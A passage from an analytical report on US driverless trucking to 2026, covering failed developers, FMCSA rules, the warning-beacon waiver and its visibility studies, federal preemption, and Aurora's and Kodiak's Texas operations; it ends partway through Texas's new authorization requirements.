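TuSimple's most serious commercial loss came during this dispute, when the truck maker Navistar ended their partnership. The two had planned to start selling a truck built for automated driving in 2025. TuSimple had not told Navistar about the April crash right away, though FreightWaves does not report that this caused the split. Without Navistar, TuSimple lost that way of moving from converted test trucks to a product it could sell in large numbers. Its shares, which had sold for $40 when it went public, closed at $1.80 on the day it announced the end of the federal investigation.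 In December 2023, the company said it would wind down its US business and concentrate on Asia.

The crash contributed to TuSimple's decline by damaging its reputation, but disputes over who controlled the company and the loss of its manufacturing partner probably did more to end its US business. TuSimple had repaired the fault it identified, paid no penalty and still had cash.

Embark, another developer, closed without having put a driverless truck into service. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2022 the company was still not running unmanned tests on public highways because its technology did not meet its own safety standards. This caution may have been good for safety, but Embark had to keep raising money while it waited. In March 2023, it laid off most of its staff. Its co-founder Alex Rodrigues told them that investors had turned away from companies without revenue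 and that delays at truck manufacturers had pushed back large-scale deployment. Applied Intuition, a maker of simulation software, bought Embark that year for about $71 million.

Waymo withdrew from trucking in July 2023, when its chief executives said they would put most truck development aside to concentrate on the driverless ride service it was already running. A lack of funds is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo's parent, Alphabet, was wealthy. Locomation, which had linked trucks in platoons between Pittsburgh and Michigan, had also closed by then. Its plan kept a human driver in the lead truck, so its failure is little evidence about driverless trucks.

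Gatik, which had chosen the shortest route and the lightest trucks, stayed in business. Abruzzo's 2025 presentation listed Gatik, Aurora, Stack and Waymo among the companies working in Arizona.

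## Federal trucking rules written for a human driver, 2018 to 2026

A state could allow driverless trucks, but carriers hauling interstate freight also had to follow FMCSA rules. Those rules assume a human driver who holds a license, gets tired, checks the brakes and can set out warning triangles. From 2018, federal officials took the view that most of these rules did not apply when no human was driving. The triangle requirement was harder to set aside because a stopped truck endangers other traffic whether or not anyone is aboard, and FMCSA took more than three and a half years to settle the question.

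### An interpretation instead of a rule

In its October 2018 guidance, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, DOT announced that FMCSA's regulations would no longer assume that a commercial driver was always human or that a human was necessarily aboard. In a 2019 notice, FMCSA asked the public how each group of rules should change, from licensing and working hours to inspection. In a 2023 notice, it asked further questions, including how to regulate the people who assist trucks remotely.

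FMCSA uses notices of this kind only to collect comments. It must then propose a rule, take comments on it and issue a final version. The agency described that work as "currently underway" in December 2024 but missed its August 2026 date for a proposal, more than seven years after the first notice.

The interpretation let companies operate in the meantime. However, it could only remove a driver's duties, while a new rule could also replace them with requirements such as a sensor check. An interpretation is also easier to reverse than a rule. FMCSA had already changed its interpretation once, so a company building terminals for driverless trucks depends on later officials keeping the current one.

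### What carriers do about each duty

Federal rules require a commercial license for anyone driving a tractor-trailer. When an ADS drives, nobody needs that license, and the ADS takes no federal driving test. But FMCSA has used the human license to limit what some driverless trucks haul. *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (FMCSA, 2026) let Aurora use flashing lights instead of warning triangles, but excluded any trip for which a human driver would need a special license endorsement. That ruled out tankers, double and triple trailers, and hazardous loads. These are harder for people to handle, but FMCSA had no test of whether they are harder for an ADS.

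A human may drive a truck for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, which is about 715 miles at 65 mph. The limit exists because people get tired, so there is little reason to apply it to software. A driverless truck needs to stop only for fuel, inspections and loading. Because a safety driver must still obey the limit, a developer gains the extra hours only by removing that person, and so has a strong commercial reason to do it.

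Drivers must also pass a medical examination at least every two years and take drug and alcohol tests. In 2019, FMCSA asked whether people who monitor or control trucks remotely should meet any of the medical standards, but no rule has followed. The existing rules would probably apply to a remote driver, but they do not clearly cover remote assistants. Poor eyesight or drug use could affect an assistant's advice.

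Before each trip, a driver must be satisfied that the brakes, tires, lights and other equipment work. A driverless carrier gives this job to technicians at the terminal. The driver must also check that the cargo is secure within the first 50 miles, then at least every three hours or 150 miles. The rule exempts sealed trailers that the driver has been ordered not to open, so sealed dry vans and containers are much easier to run without a driver than open flatbeds. A driverless flatbed would need a place to stop on the way and someone there to check the straps.

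After a breakdown, a driverless carrier has to send people to the truck, since remote assistants can't change a tire or talk to police in person. Holland & Knight (2026) reported growing federal scrutiny of oversight and emergency response, including a warning letter NHTSA sent to developers of driverless systems on July 8, 2026.

### Roadside inspection with nobody to press the brake

State officers inspect trucks at weigh stations and beside the road, using procedures from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of enforcement agencies and industry members. In a full inspection, an officer examines the truck from underneath, checks the driver's documents and asks the driver to work the lights and brakes. The last two steps can't be done when the cab is empty.

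In 2022, the alliance introduced an enhanced inspection that takes place before departure. It works as follows:

1. Carrier employees who have completed the alliance's training inspect the truck at its starting point.
2. The carrier repairs every defect they find before it sends the truck out.
3. On the road, the truck tells officers electronically that it has passed, that its ADS is working and that it is within its operational design domain.
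4. Officers let it pass inspection stations, but can still stop it if they see an immediate danger, and can inspect it after a crash.
5. Trained employees inspect it again at set intervals.

This is stricter than an ordinary roadside inspection, in which officers take a truck off the road only for serious defects. It also covers every trip, while officers can inspect only a sample of trucks. But the inspectors work for the carrier, which wants its trucks to leave on time. The procedure would work better if state officers also made surprise visits to terminals and compared their findings with the carrier's.

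The inspection also reveals little about how well the software drives. It probably would not have found the fault that made TuSimple's truck swerve into a barrier in 2022, because the truck's brakes and tires could have been perfect and its computer could have appeared to work.

No federal rule requires the enhanced inspection. Lockridge reports that FMCSA was still developing proposed rules on the inspection, repair and maintenance of automated trucks in September 2026. Until it finishes, states and carriers decide whether to use the procedure.

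### The triangle rule

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the triangles go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a curve or hilltop hides the truck, the driver places a triangle farther back so that approaching traffic sees it sooner.

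A driverless carrier could try to comply by keeping crews along the route. A crew traveling at 65 mph could be no more than about 11 miles from a truck to reach it within ten minutes. Each crew would cover about 22 miles of highway, so a 200-mile route would need nine or ten crews on duty whenever a truck was out. That would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver.

Waymo and Aurora asked FMCSA for a five-year exemption that would let trucks use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead of warning triangles. According to FMCSA's decision on the request, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the companies argued that placing triangles was "not feasible" with nobody aboard and that the alternatives would cost too much. The request also covered "similarly situated companies."

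FMCSA published the request in March 2023 and received 51 comments, of which 25 supported it, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Supporters included truck makers, developers, trucking associations and the National Fraternal Order of Police. Opponents included several transport unions, tow-truck operators and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses. Safety groups were divided. The Institute for Safer Trucking supported the request because placing triangles puts drivers at "significant risk", while the Truck Safety Coalition wanted more evidence and pointed out that automated trucks had no performance standards to meet.

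The main technical objection was that a beacon cannot be moved, so a curve, a hill or a tall trailer might hide it. An electrical failure might also put it out, and it might be of little use if the truck were lying on its side. The companies replied that the beacons could draw on two separate power supplies, that triangles fail too, and that the beacons would come on immediately, while a driver may take ten minutes to place the triangles.

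A beacon on the cab is also farther from approaching traffic than the last warning triangle. The cab of a tractor-trailer is about 50 feet ahead of the trailer's rear doors, and the last triangle is 200 feet behind them. A motorist at 65 mph covers that 250 feet in a little over two and a half seconds. To give the same warning, the beacon has to be visible from about 250 feet farther away, which may be easy on a straight road at night but is much harder around a bend.

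### What the visibility tests found

The companies submitted two studies, both from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive around a closed track, half by day and half at night. They came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in their lane, and on the shoulder after a curve. The participants generally preferred the beacons. But when the researchers asked which device better signaled a stopped truck, eight of the ten who answered chose triangles.

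The most worrying result came on the curve, where by day all 12 drivers who met the truck marked with triangles noticed it, but only 9 of the 12 who met it with beacons did. FMCSA called the beacons' performance "significantly worse." The numbers are too small to be sure of that. If the devices were equally good, chance alone would put all three misses on the beacon side about one time in nine. But FMCSA had good reason to worry, because a light fixed to the cab should be at a disadvantage on a curve.

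Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It ran the beacons for eight minutes, then replaced them with triangles for eight minutes. It did this by day and by night on a straight road, a left curve, a right curve and just past a hilltop, which gave 64 minutes of data on each device.

Overall, drivers slowed, moved over or otherwise responded slightly more often to the beacons than to triangles, by 2.75 percent. FMCSA counted it against the application that triangles drew more responses in five of the eight tests, but this pattern looks more like chance than a real weakness. Triangles did better on the left curve only by day, and on the right curve and past the hilltop only at night. On the straight road they did better both by day and at night, but by less than 0.4 percent.

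That is moderately good evidence that motorists on a Texas interstate react to the two devices in much the same way. It is weak evidence about sharp bends, because the curves were gentle, and FMCSA found that one had a speed limit of 75 mph. The reports also did not describe the weather.

Neither study included a truck with only its flashers as a warning. Some drivers may have reacted just to a large vehicle on the shoulder, so similar results for beacons and triangles could mean that both work well or that neither adds much.

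### From refusal to approval

FMCSA refused the exemption in a decision published on December 27, 2024. It objected to the limited data and to the breadth of the request, which covered "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles." FMCSA invited a narrower application that named the companies, defined the beacons and specified where the trucks would use them.

In January 2025, Aurora sued FMCSA, DOT and their leaders, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. It argued that the refusal was holding back autonomous trucking. That October, before any reported ruling, FMCSA gave Aurora temporary permission, which the company announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025). Truck Drivers US reported that Aurora then planned to drop the suit. Other companies with Level 4 trucks could also use the permission,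 according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025), and Kodiak, another truck developer, soon did.

This permission was a waiver, which can last up to three months and, unlike an exemption, does not require FMCSA to seek public comment first. FMCSA kept renewing it until October 9, 2026, so the beacons operated for a year under temporary permissions.

The law allows waivers only for "unique" events. In a letter to Aurora, FMCSA (2026) argued that the use of beacons qualified because operating a truck without a driver who could place warning devices "has never occurred previously." That claim is hard to accept because Starsky had run a truck with nobody aboard in 2019, TuSimple had done so in 2021, and FMCSA had already granted two waivers for the same operation.

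The letter's safety argument was better because its conditions addressed most of FMCSA's 2024 objections. Carriers now had to identify themselves to FMCSA and run their trucks mainly on Interstates, where sharp curves and steep crests are less common. The beacons had to meet a set standard and have backup power.

The visibility evidence, however, still came from the same two studies. In 2024, FMCSA had criticized them for not testing a truck without a device. In 2026, it reasoned that because nobody knew how much triangles improved safety, it was enough that motorists reacted to beacons and triangles at similar rates. This reasoning is defensible, since the law requires only that an exemption be at least as safe as the existing rule, but FMCSA could have reasoned the same way in 2024. By 2026, the agency had new leaders after the January 2025 change of administration and was facing a lawsuit.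 Either may have influenced the result as much as the new conditions did.

Aurora also applied for a new five-year exemption. FMCSA published the application in April 2026 and granted it in October, according to Cuba Headlines' *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (2026). The exemption runs from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031. The table compares the three versions.

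| | Request refused in 2024 | Waiver from January 2026 | Exemption from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years | Three months | Five years |
| Who may use it | Any similar company, without telling FMCSA | Aurora, and carriers that certify in writing that they can comply | Aurora, and carriers that notify FMCSA and show they comply |
| Where | Nationwide | Mainly Interstates | Within each truck's tested domain |
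| Beacons | Flexible design and position | Amber, at least 100 inches above the ground, with backup power | Amber, with set brightness and backup power |
| Time allowed to switch on | No limit proposed | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reports to FMCSA | Too little monitoring, in FMCSA's view | Crashes within five days, other data at the end of the term | Certain crashes within five days, other data every year |

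Five minutes is still generous for a light that a computer switches on, particularly since Waymo and Aurora had promised an immediate warning.

### Ten hours of beacon use

The waivers let Aurora collect evidence from real breakdowns and other stops. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of the new application, reports that 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles between October 10, 2025, and January 9, 2026. Their beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no malfunctions, and no collisions while the trucks were stopped with the beacons on.

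The half million miles are mostly irrelevant, because a beacon matters only when the truck is stopped. Ten hours without a collision is very little evidence. Even if cars hit stopped trucks on average once every ten hours of beacon use, a disastrous rate, more than a third of ten-hour periods would pass without a collision. The figures are better evidence that the beacons switch on reliably.

Aurora expects to have thousands of trucks using the exemption within five years. At the rate of use under the first waiver, 2,000 trucks would use their beacons for about 2,400 hours a year, enough to reveal a serious problem. Outsiders might not see those data, because the waivers let a carrier mark its reports as confidential business information, which FMCSA agreed to withhold as far as the law allowed.

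Opponents made much the same case in 2026 as in 2023. OOIDA argued that the evidence covered too narrow a range of weather, lighting, traffic and roads. A commenter quoted by CDLLife warned that some motorists might not recognize a stopped truck until they were dangerously close. The Texas Trucking Association replied that the beacons were at least as effective as the existing devices, and suggested that FMCSA might eventually allow them on all trucks.

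That suggestion has some merit. The clearest benefit of a beacon is that nobody has to walk along a highway, but a truck with nobody aboard has no driver to put in that danger. The benefit would be much greater for trucks with human drivers, which the exemption does not cover.

### What the exemption meant for state law

While a waiver was in force, no state could enforce a conflicting law against a carrier using it in interstate commerce. A state trooper could not, for example, cite an Aurora truck on an interstate trip for having no triangles behind it. States could choose whether to allow beacons for freight moving only within their borders.

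This override covered only warning devices, so states could still require a person in the cab. But it shows that Congress has already let FMCSA set aside state trucking rules on particular points, and DOT now wants to do so on a much larger scale.

### The September 2026 strategy

The U.S. Department of Transportation published its national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3, 2026. The strategy sets out the department's goals and main planned activities up to 2030, according to the department's web page for it, *America Leads* (2026). For trucks, Lockridge considers the long-delayed FMCSA rule perhaps the most important part. That rule would have to settle how driver qualifications, working hours and roadside inspections apply when there is no driver.

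The strategy also includes plans for freight corridors across state lines. A truck going from Texas to California on Interstate 10 passes through New Mexico and Arizona, and one state that refuses driverless trucks can block the whole route. A corridor would help companies plan where to put terminals and inspections, but each state along it would still have to allow the trucks unless federal law overrode its rules.

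In October 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to federal vehicle standards that would let automated vehicles carry special lights and leave out manual controls they do not need (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). Leaving out the controls would mainly help manufacturers of trucks without a cab. The lights could be more useful to state police, who cannot easily tell from another vehicle whether a person or an automated driving system is driving.

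Fischer describes the strategy as guidance that creates no binding obligations but indicates how DOT is likely to regulate and enforce. *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*, a report in The Trucker, notes that the announcement set goals without outlining how to reach them. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in late October the department was still working to update its regulations.

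### Whether Congress should override the states

DOT cannot override state laws on driverless trucks with a strategy document, so it has asked Congress for help. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had presented an earlier framework as a step toward "a single national standard," according to Future Transport News' *Trump Administration Introduces New US Automated Vehicle Framework*. In a letter that Holland & Knight quoted in July 2026, Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot program with authority to override state laws. He also called for mandatory safety management systems (a company's formal procedures for finding and controlling risks) and for national data sharing.

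Representative Vince Fong of California introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025. The bill would allow Level 4 and 5 trucks to operate across state lines with nobody aboard, and would override conflicting state laws. Duffy was still asking for authority over state laws a year later, so Congress had not granted it by then.

Developers and many carriers argue that long-distance trucks cannot operate under different rules in every state. The argument is stronger for trucks than for robotaxis, which usually stay within one metropolitan area. Trucking also has a precedent for uniform rules, since drivers already follow the same federal limits on working hours on any interstate trip.

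The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, has pressed states to require a trained person in heavy automated trucks. A federal law overriding state rules could cancel any such requirement the union wins. Depending on its wording, the law could also end the authorization system that Texas, which welcomes the trucks, created in 2025.

Safety groups complained in the beacon dispute that performance standards were missing, and the same complaint applies here. If Congress overrode state rules now, it would remove the only reviews some trucks must pass before running with nobody aboard. Duffy's proposed safety systems and data sharing could partly compensate, but only if federal officials had the staff and authority to check them. The case for replacing state rules with a single national rule will be much stronger once FMCSA has written that rule.

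## Commercial driverless freight in Texas, 2024 to 2026

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in late April 2025. By October 2026, it had reported more than 500,000 driverless miles, on routes as far west as Phoenix, but an observer had sat behind the wheel for most of those miles. Aurora introduced trucks without an observer in July 2026. By then, another developer, Kodiak, had been hauling sand in West Texas with empty cabs for more than a year, mainly on private roads, and was still preparing its first driverless highway trip.

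### Why an observer returned to the cab

According to Kalkine's *Why Aurora Innovation Inc AUR went down today*, Aurora's trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver, or only five or six one-way trips, when the company announced regular deliveries. An observer rode in the back of the cab on some of those trips.

Later in May, PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to put a person behind the wheel. Aurora agreed and moved the observer "from the back seat to the front seat." Aurora said PACCAR had asked because the truck contained prototype parts, and maintained that the ADS could drive safely without anyone there. That month's headlines about a human returning to the wheel referred to this observer, not to a safety driver.

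Aurora continued to count these trips as driverless. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), it reported passing 100,000 driverless miles in early October. It also promised a new fleet for the following spring that would run "without a partner-requested observer," so the existing trucks must still have been carrying one.

There is a reasonable case for counting the miles this way, since the ADS does all the driving if the observer never touches the controls. But once the observer moved to the front seat, they could reach the wheel and brake, so the miles became weaker evidence of how a truck performs without human help when something goes wrong.

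No Texas or federal rule required the observer. PACCAR may have been cautious because a faulty steering or braking part could expose a manufacturer to lawsuits whoever was driving. Because of its request, Aurora kept a person in the cab for about 14 months, although the Texas legislature had allowed empty cabs since 2017. Aurora eventually worked around the request by adding trucks from another manufacturer.

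### Night driving and the route to El Paso

Aurora finished validating driverless operation at night in July 2025, earlier than it had expected. The company estimated that night driving more than doubled how much it could use each truck. A driverless truck that has to park at sunset loses much of its advantage over one with a human driver, who can work into the evening.

The second route opened in October 2025 and ran 600 miles west from Fort Worth to El Paso. Aurora chose it partly because carriers find it hard to staff. At 65 mph, the drive takes more than nine of the 11 hours that federal rules allow, so one long delay can leave a human driver short of the destination. At first, Aurora validated only the westbound direction, so trucks presumably returned with a safety driver.

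West Texas also has dust storms, which can cut visibility on a highway within minutes. Aurora designed the system to slow down in dust and, if the sensors lose too much of their view, to pull over or leave the highway. Aurora reported that its combined sensors had twice the range of cameras alone in dense dust. Pulling over in a storm is still risky because drivers coming up behind can't see well either.

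### What bad weather had cost

Aurora's safety report before the launch did not make clear whether its driverless trucks could run in rain. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), a software release in early 2026 first allowed them to run driverless in rain, fog and heavy wind. During 2025, bad weather of all kinds had constrained driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time.

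That is a large restriction for a freight service, and it affects how to read Aurora's report that 100 percent of its deliveries were on time over the same period. The company could have done this by scheduling around the forecast or by sending a supervised truck when it rained. The figure probably reflects good planning more than how often a driverless truck was available.

The 2026 release left some limits in place. In its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora said its next release would add support for more severe rain and the full range of complicated construction zones on its highway routes. Both were therefore at least partly outside the driverless domain a year after the launch. Construction zones are an important condition on Texas interstates, and Otto's truck had struggled with one in Denver in 2016.

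### Into New Mexico and Arizona

The same early 2026 release opened the return trip from El Paso and both directions between El Paso and Phoenix, a 400-mile stretch of Interstate 10 that crosses southern New Mexico. This stretch and the Fort Worth route formed a continuous run of more than 1,000 miles through three states.

Removing the driver brings a much larger benefit on a 1,000-mile route than on a shorter one. At 65 mph, the trip takes about 15 and a half hours of driving. A human driving alone would have to stop for ten hours on the way, so the trip would take more than 25. Two drivers taking turns could match the driverless truck's time, but the carrier would have to pay both. Aurora could not get the full benefit while its trucks carried observers, who also need rest.

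Aurora next turned to the route between Dallas and Laredo, which is more than 400 miles long and passes through Waco, Austin and San Antonio. Laredo is the busiest land crossing for US trade with Mexico. The company began supervised runs on the route in February 2026 and declared it ready for driverless trucks at the end of March, about six weeks later.

Six weeks is a short time to encounter the rare events that matter most for safety. Aurora argues that the "self-similarity of the U.S. interstate highway system" helps, because lanes, signs and ramps follow common standards and a system that has learned one interstate has learned most of the next. The remaining work is largely mapping, and Aurora says its software now builds parts of the map with little or no human help. The argument is plausible for open highway but less convincing for the middle of Austin or San Antonio, where traffic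 is denser and exits are closer together. Texas did not yet require any outside approval, so Aurora alone decided when the route was ready.

Aurora's route counts can overstate the extent of its driverless service. Aurora counted ten routes in a February release (Aurora, 2026) and 12 in the May letter. It appears to count each direction separately. The May figure also included Dallas to Oklahoma City, where the trucks still had safety drivers.

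### Miles and trucks by date

Aurora's letters give cumulative driverless miles and sometimes the number of trucks. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, a robotics blog post (Paxton, 2026), gives the mileage total for June 2026, and *Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the total for October. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, gave the July truck count on an earnings call, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*.

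| Date | Driverless miles to date | Trucks | Person in the cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 1,200 | – | Observer in the back on some trips, then in the driver's seat |
| Early September 2025 | About 50,000 | – | Observer in the driver's seat |
| Early October 2025 | Over 100,000 | 5 | Observer in the driver's seat |
| January 2026 | Over 250,000 | 10 in December, then fewer | Observer in the driver's seat |
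| April 2026 | Over 370,000 | A reduced fleet | Observer in the driver's seat |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | – | Observer in the driver's seat |
| July 2026 | – | 25 | Nobody in the newest trucks |
| October 2026 | Over 500,000 | – | Nobody in the newest trucks |

Aurora's weekly mileage was fairly flat for most of this period, although the company described its growth as accelerating. Its trucks added about 50,000 miles in the five weeks before early October 2025, or about 10,000 a week. They kept up roughly that pace until January, then averaged about 9,000 a week until April. The dates are approximate, so small differences between these weekly averages mean little.

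Aurora cut its driverless fleet from ten trucks in December to fewer in early 2026 because it wanted the others for validating routes and preparing its new hardware. It kept the mileage up by driving each remaining truck more. The trucks working for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, which Aurora converts to an annual rate of more than 225,000 miles. Otto's test driver had said a human drives about 2,500 miles a week, so the Werner trucks were covering at least 60 percent more. Aurora claims its trucks get more than double the use of a traditional truck.

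The mileage for summer 2026 is harder to explain. If the trucks had just passed 500,000 miles when Nordqvist wrote on October 5, they had added about 60,000 since June, or about 4,000 miles a week. One truck at the Werner rate could have driven that far, but Urmson had reported 25 trucks operating in July. Either Aurora passed 500,000 miles well before October, or most of those trucks were doing something other than driverless freight, such as supervised testing.

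Supervised trucks still carried most of Aurora's freight. The company's total commercial miles rose from 4.5 million at the end of January 2026 to 5.3 million at the end of April. Driverless miles grew by about 120,000 over roughly the same months, or 15 percent of the increase. Safety drivers must also have been aboard for most of the 500,000 miles that 34 Aurora trucks drove in the first three months of the warning-beacon waiver, because Aurora added only about 150,000 driverless miles that autumn and winter.

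Aurora also streams video from its driverless trucks on YouTube, and by October 2025 viewers had watched more than 6,000 hours of it. The video shows the trucks keeping their lanes and passing slower traffic. The stream is welcome because the industry discloses little, but it can't replace a record of hard braking or requests for remote help.

### Trucks with nobody aboard

Aurora was able to run without an observer by using International LT tractors. Their maker, formerly called Navistar, had ended its partnership with TuSimple in 2022. Aurora took responsibility for equipping the trucks for driverless operation and hired the engineering company Roush to do the installation. Aurora had planned to launch them by the end of June 2026. Lockridge reported the launch on July 22, so the delay was about three weeks.

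Aurora designed the new hardware to last a million miles, or more than four years at the Werner trucks' rate, and expected it to cost less than half as much as the first version. The new long-range lidar detects objects a kilometer away, about twice as far as before, though the extra range helps only where the road is straight enough to see that far. At 65 mph, a truck takes more than 34 seconds to travel a kilometer.

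Urmson said on the July call that only "a handful" of the 25 trucks were the new model. Aurora's trucks had therefore driven few miles with nobody in the cab by that summer, and the 440,000 miles reported for June included almost none. Aurora's headline total combines trips with and without an observer, although removing the observer is the larger step.

### Driving to the customer's gate

For its first year, Aurora mostly ran trucks between its own terminals. A human driver then had to collect each trailer and deliver it to the customer, which added to the cost. Aurora expected to earn most of its 2026 revenue from direct trips between customers' sites, which require the truck to handle surface streets, gates and loading yards.

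Driving on streets poses different problems from driving on the interstate. In Houston, the trucks already drove seven miles of streets between the highway and the terminal. In spring 2026, Aurora began supervised tests at weigh stations and truck-stop fuel pumps. Highway trucks have driven least in places like these, where people walk between vehicles and few markings show who goes first.

One of the first of these services was to haul sand for oil and gas wells. Detmar Logistics moves the sand 60 miles from a mine at Monahans to its site in Midland, four-fifths of the way on Interstate 20. Aurora planned to run the trucks for more than 20 hours a day, and Detmar hoped to double the amount it could carry. Supervised trips had begun by February 2026, and driverless trips were to start when the International trucks arrived. The route suits automation because it is short and repetitive and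 the wells need sand around the clock.

By May 2026, Aurora had seven customers for its driverless service, including the food distributor McLane. The largest prospective order came from the carrier Hirschbach, which signed a nonbinding memorandum of understanding for 500 trucks, with deliveries from 2027. The companies still had to agree on a contract. Hirschbach would own and operate the trucks and pay Aurora for the driving. Until then, Aurora had run its own trucks and charged for moving freight. The contract will need to specify who owns the ADS, because Texas treats that owner as the operator when it enforces traffic law.

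### The target of 200 trucks

In October 2025, Aurora had five driverless trucks and planned to have hundreds by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. It met its smaller goal of ten by the end of 2025. In February 2026, it set its 2026 target at more than 200 and repeated that figure in May. In its second-quarter results, Aurora still expected to put "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year."

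On the July call, Urmson expected 20 to 25 International trucks by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks in all by December. Including the older models, Aurora would have had about 45 trucks at the start of October and would have needed to add about 12 a week to reach the December target. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 20 a week, by the end of 2026. Aurora could therefore meet its target in theory, but only if production rose quickly through the autumn and each truck could start work soon after leaving the workshop.

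Aurora released its third-quarter results on October 28, 2026. Wilder (2026), in *Analysts’ Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)*, reports revenue of $3 million, three times that of the same quarter in 2025 and almost exactly what analysts expected. Revenue is a useful check on the truck target because Aurora had estimated that 200 trucks would bring in about $80 million a year, or $100,000 per truck each quarter. At that rate, third-quarter revenue equaled what about 30 fully used trucks would earn, although some of it came from supervised loads.

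Aurora forecast $8 million for the fourth quarter, equivalent to 80 trucks working for the whole three months. It could therefore reach 200 trucks only if most of them arrived near the end of the year. With the $6 million earned in the first three quarters, the total would be $14 million, the bottom of Aurora's 2026 forecast of $14 million to $16 million, so the results were on schedule, but nearly all of the promised growth was still to come.

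The business still earns very little compared with what it costs. Aurora lost about 12 cents a share in the third quarter, or roughly $240 million, which was 80 times its revenue. It had nearly $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of March 2026 and planned to spend an average of about $205 million a quarter. At that rate, the money would last until about the autumn of 2027, unless revenue rose or the company sold more shares, as it has done regularly. Embark closed when its investors lost patience before its first driverless run. Aurora also depends on investors' patience, but it is in a stronger position because it has a working service to show them.

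Several analysts lowered their price targets for the shares the day after the results, including Needham, which cut its target from $13 to $10 but still recommended the stock. On November 5, the shares traded at $4.03, well below their 50-day average of $5.56. On November 24, the law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld announced in its *AUR Stock Drop Notice* (2026) that it was investigating on behalf of investors after the shares fell 13 percent. Law firms routinely issue such notices to find clients after a share price drops. The investigation is not a regulator's inquiry or evidence of a problem with the trucks.

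At an investor day on September 23, Aurora set a goal of 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, 150 times its target for 2026. Roush's planned rate of 1,000 a year is too low to meet that goal, so Aurora is counting on a third version of its hardware and on truck makers to install it on their own assembly lines. The supplier AUMOVIO plans to start making the hardware in New Braunfels, Texas, in the second half of 2027.

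### Kodiak's sand trucks and its highway launch

Kodiak first ran trucks without drivers on private roads. Its customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, supplies sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico. The two companies tested a driverless delivery in 2024 and began commercial runs around the end of that year, using Atlas-owned trucks with nobody in the cab.

Most of that driving took place on private roads leased for the oilfield. These roads are rough and dusty, which is hard on the sensors, and they have few painted lines for the software to follow. But the trucks travel more slowly than on an interstate and meet far less traffic, most of it driven by people who work there. The service is good evidence that Kodiak can keep driverless trucks working day after day, since no one is in the cab to rescue a truck that gets stuck. It provides little evidence of how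 well the trucks would merge at 65 mph or stop for a crash ahead.

The distinction also explains how both companies could claim to be ahead. Kodiak was hauling paid loads with no one in the cab months before Aurora's launch, and in October 2025 Aurora called itself "the only company with driverless trucks on public roads in the U.S."

Kodiak has yet to match Aurora on the highway. It had completed 93 percent of the safety case for driverless long-haul trucks by early September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and planned to start commercial service by the end of the year. The percentage measures how much of the planned work is finished, not how safe the truck is, and the last 7 percent may well include the hardest evidence to collect.

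Don Burnette, Kodiak's chief executive, gave the same timetable in an interview on September 29. Hays (2026), in *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*, reported that the company expected to deploy its first unsupervised driverless truck at the end of the year. Kodiak had therefore not launched between Dallas and Houston by the date of the interview, some 17 months after Aurora did. Deploying a single truck in late December would meet the deadline, but it would leave Kodiak closer to where Aurora was in May 2025 than to where Aurora is now.

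### Volvo and Bot Auto

Volvo supplies Aurora and also runs its own freight operation. It has begun fitting Aurora's equipment to its VNL Autonomous tractor on a pilot line in Virginia, which should cost less than converting finished trucks one by one. As of February 2026, Volvo still had to validate the truck's own low-level software before Aurora could run it driverless. Volvo plans to build hundreds of these trucks in 2027. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas.

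Working with several manufacturers protects Aurora against another request like PACCAR's. PACCAR remains a partner and plans to install the third version of Aurora's hardware in trucks on its own assembly lines.

Bot Auto is a Houston company that Xiaodi Hou started after TuSimple's directors fired him. In the summer of 2025, it announced a test run in Houston with nobody aboard. By February 2026, Aurora had narrowed its claim to being the only company with driverless "commercial trucking operations" in the heaviest class of truck on public roads. That wording excludes test runs such as Bot Auto's and lighter trucks such as Gatik's.

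### Texas begins to require authorization

Aurora launched under the 2017 law, which did not require it to notify anyone. In 2025, the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries goods or passengers commercially on public roads without a human driver. The requirement took effect on May 28, 2026.

To get it, a company must declare in writing that its vehicles:

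- can obey traffic law and meet federal vehicle standards
- carry a recording device
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails
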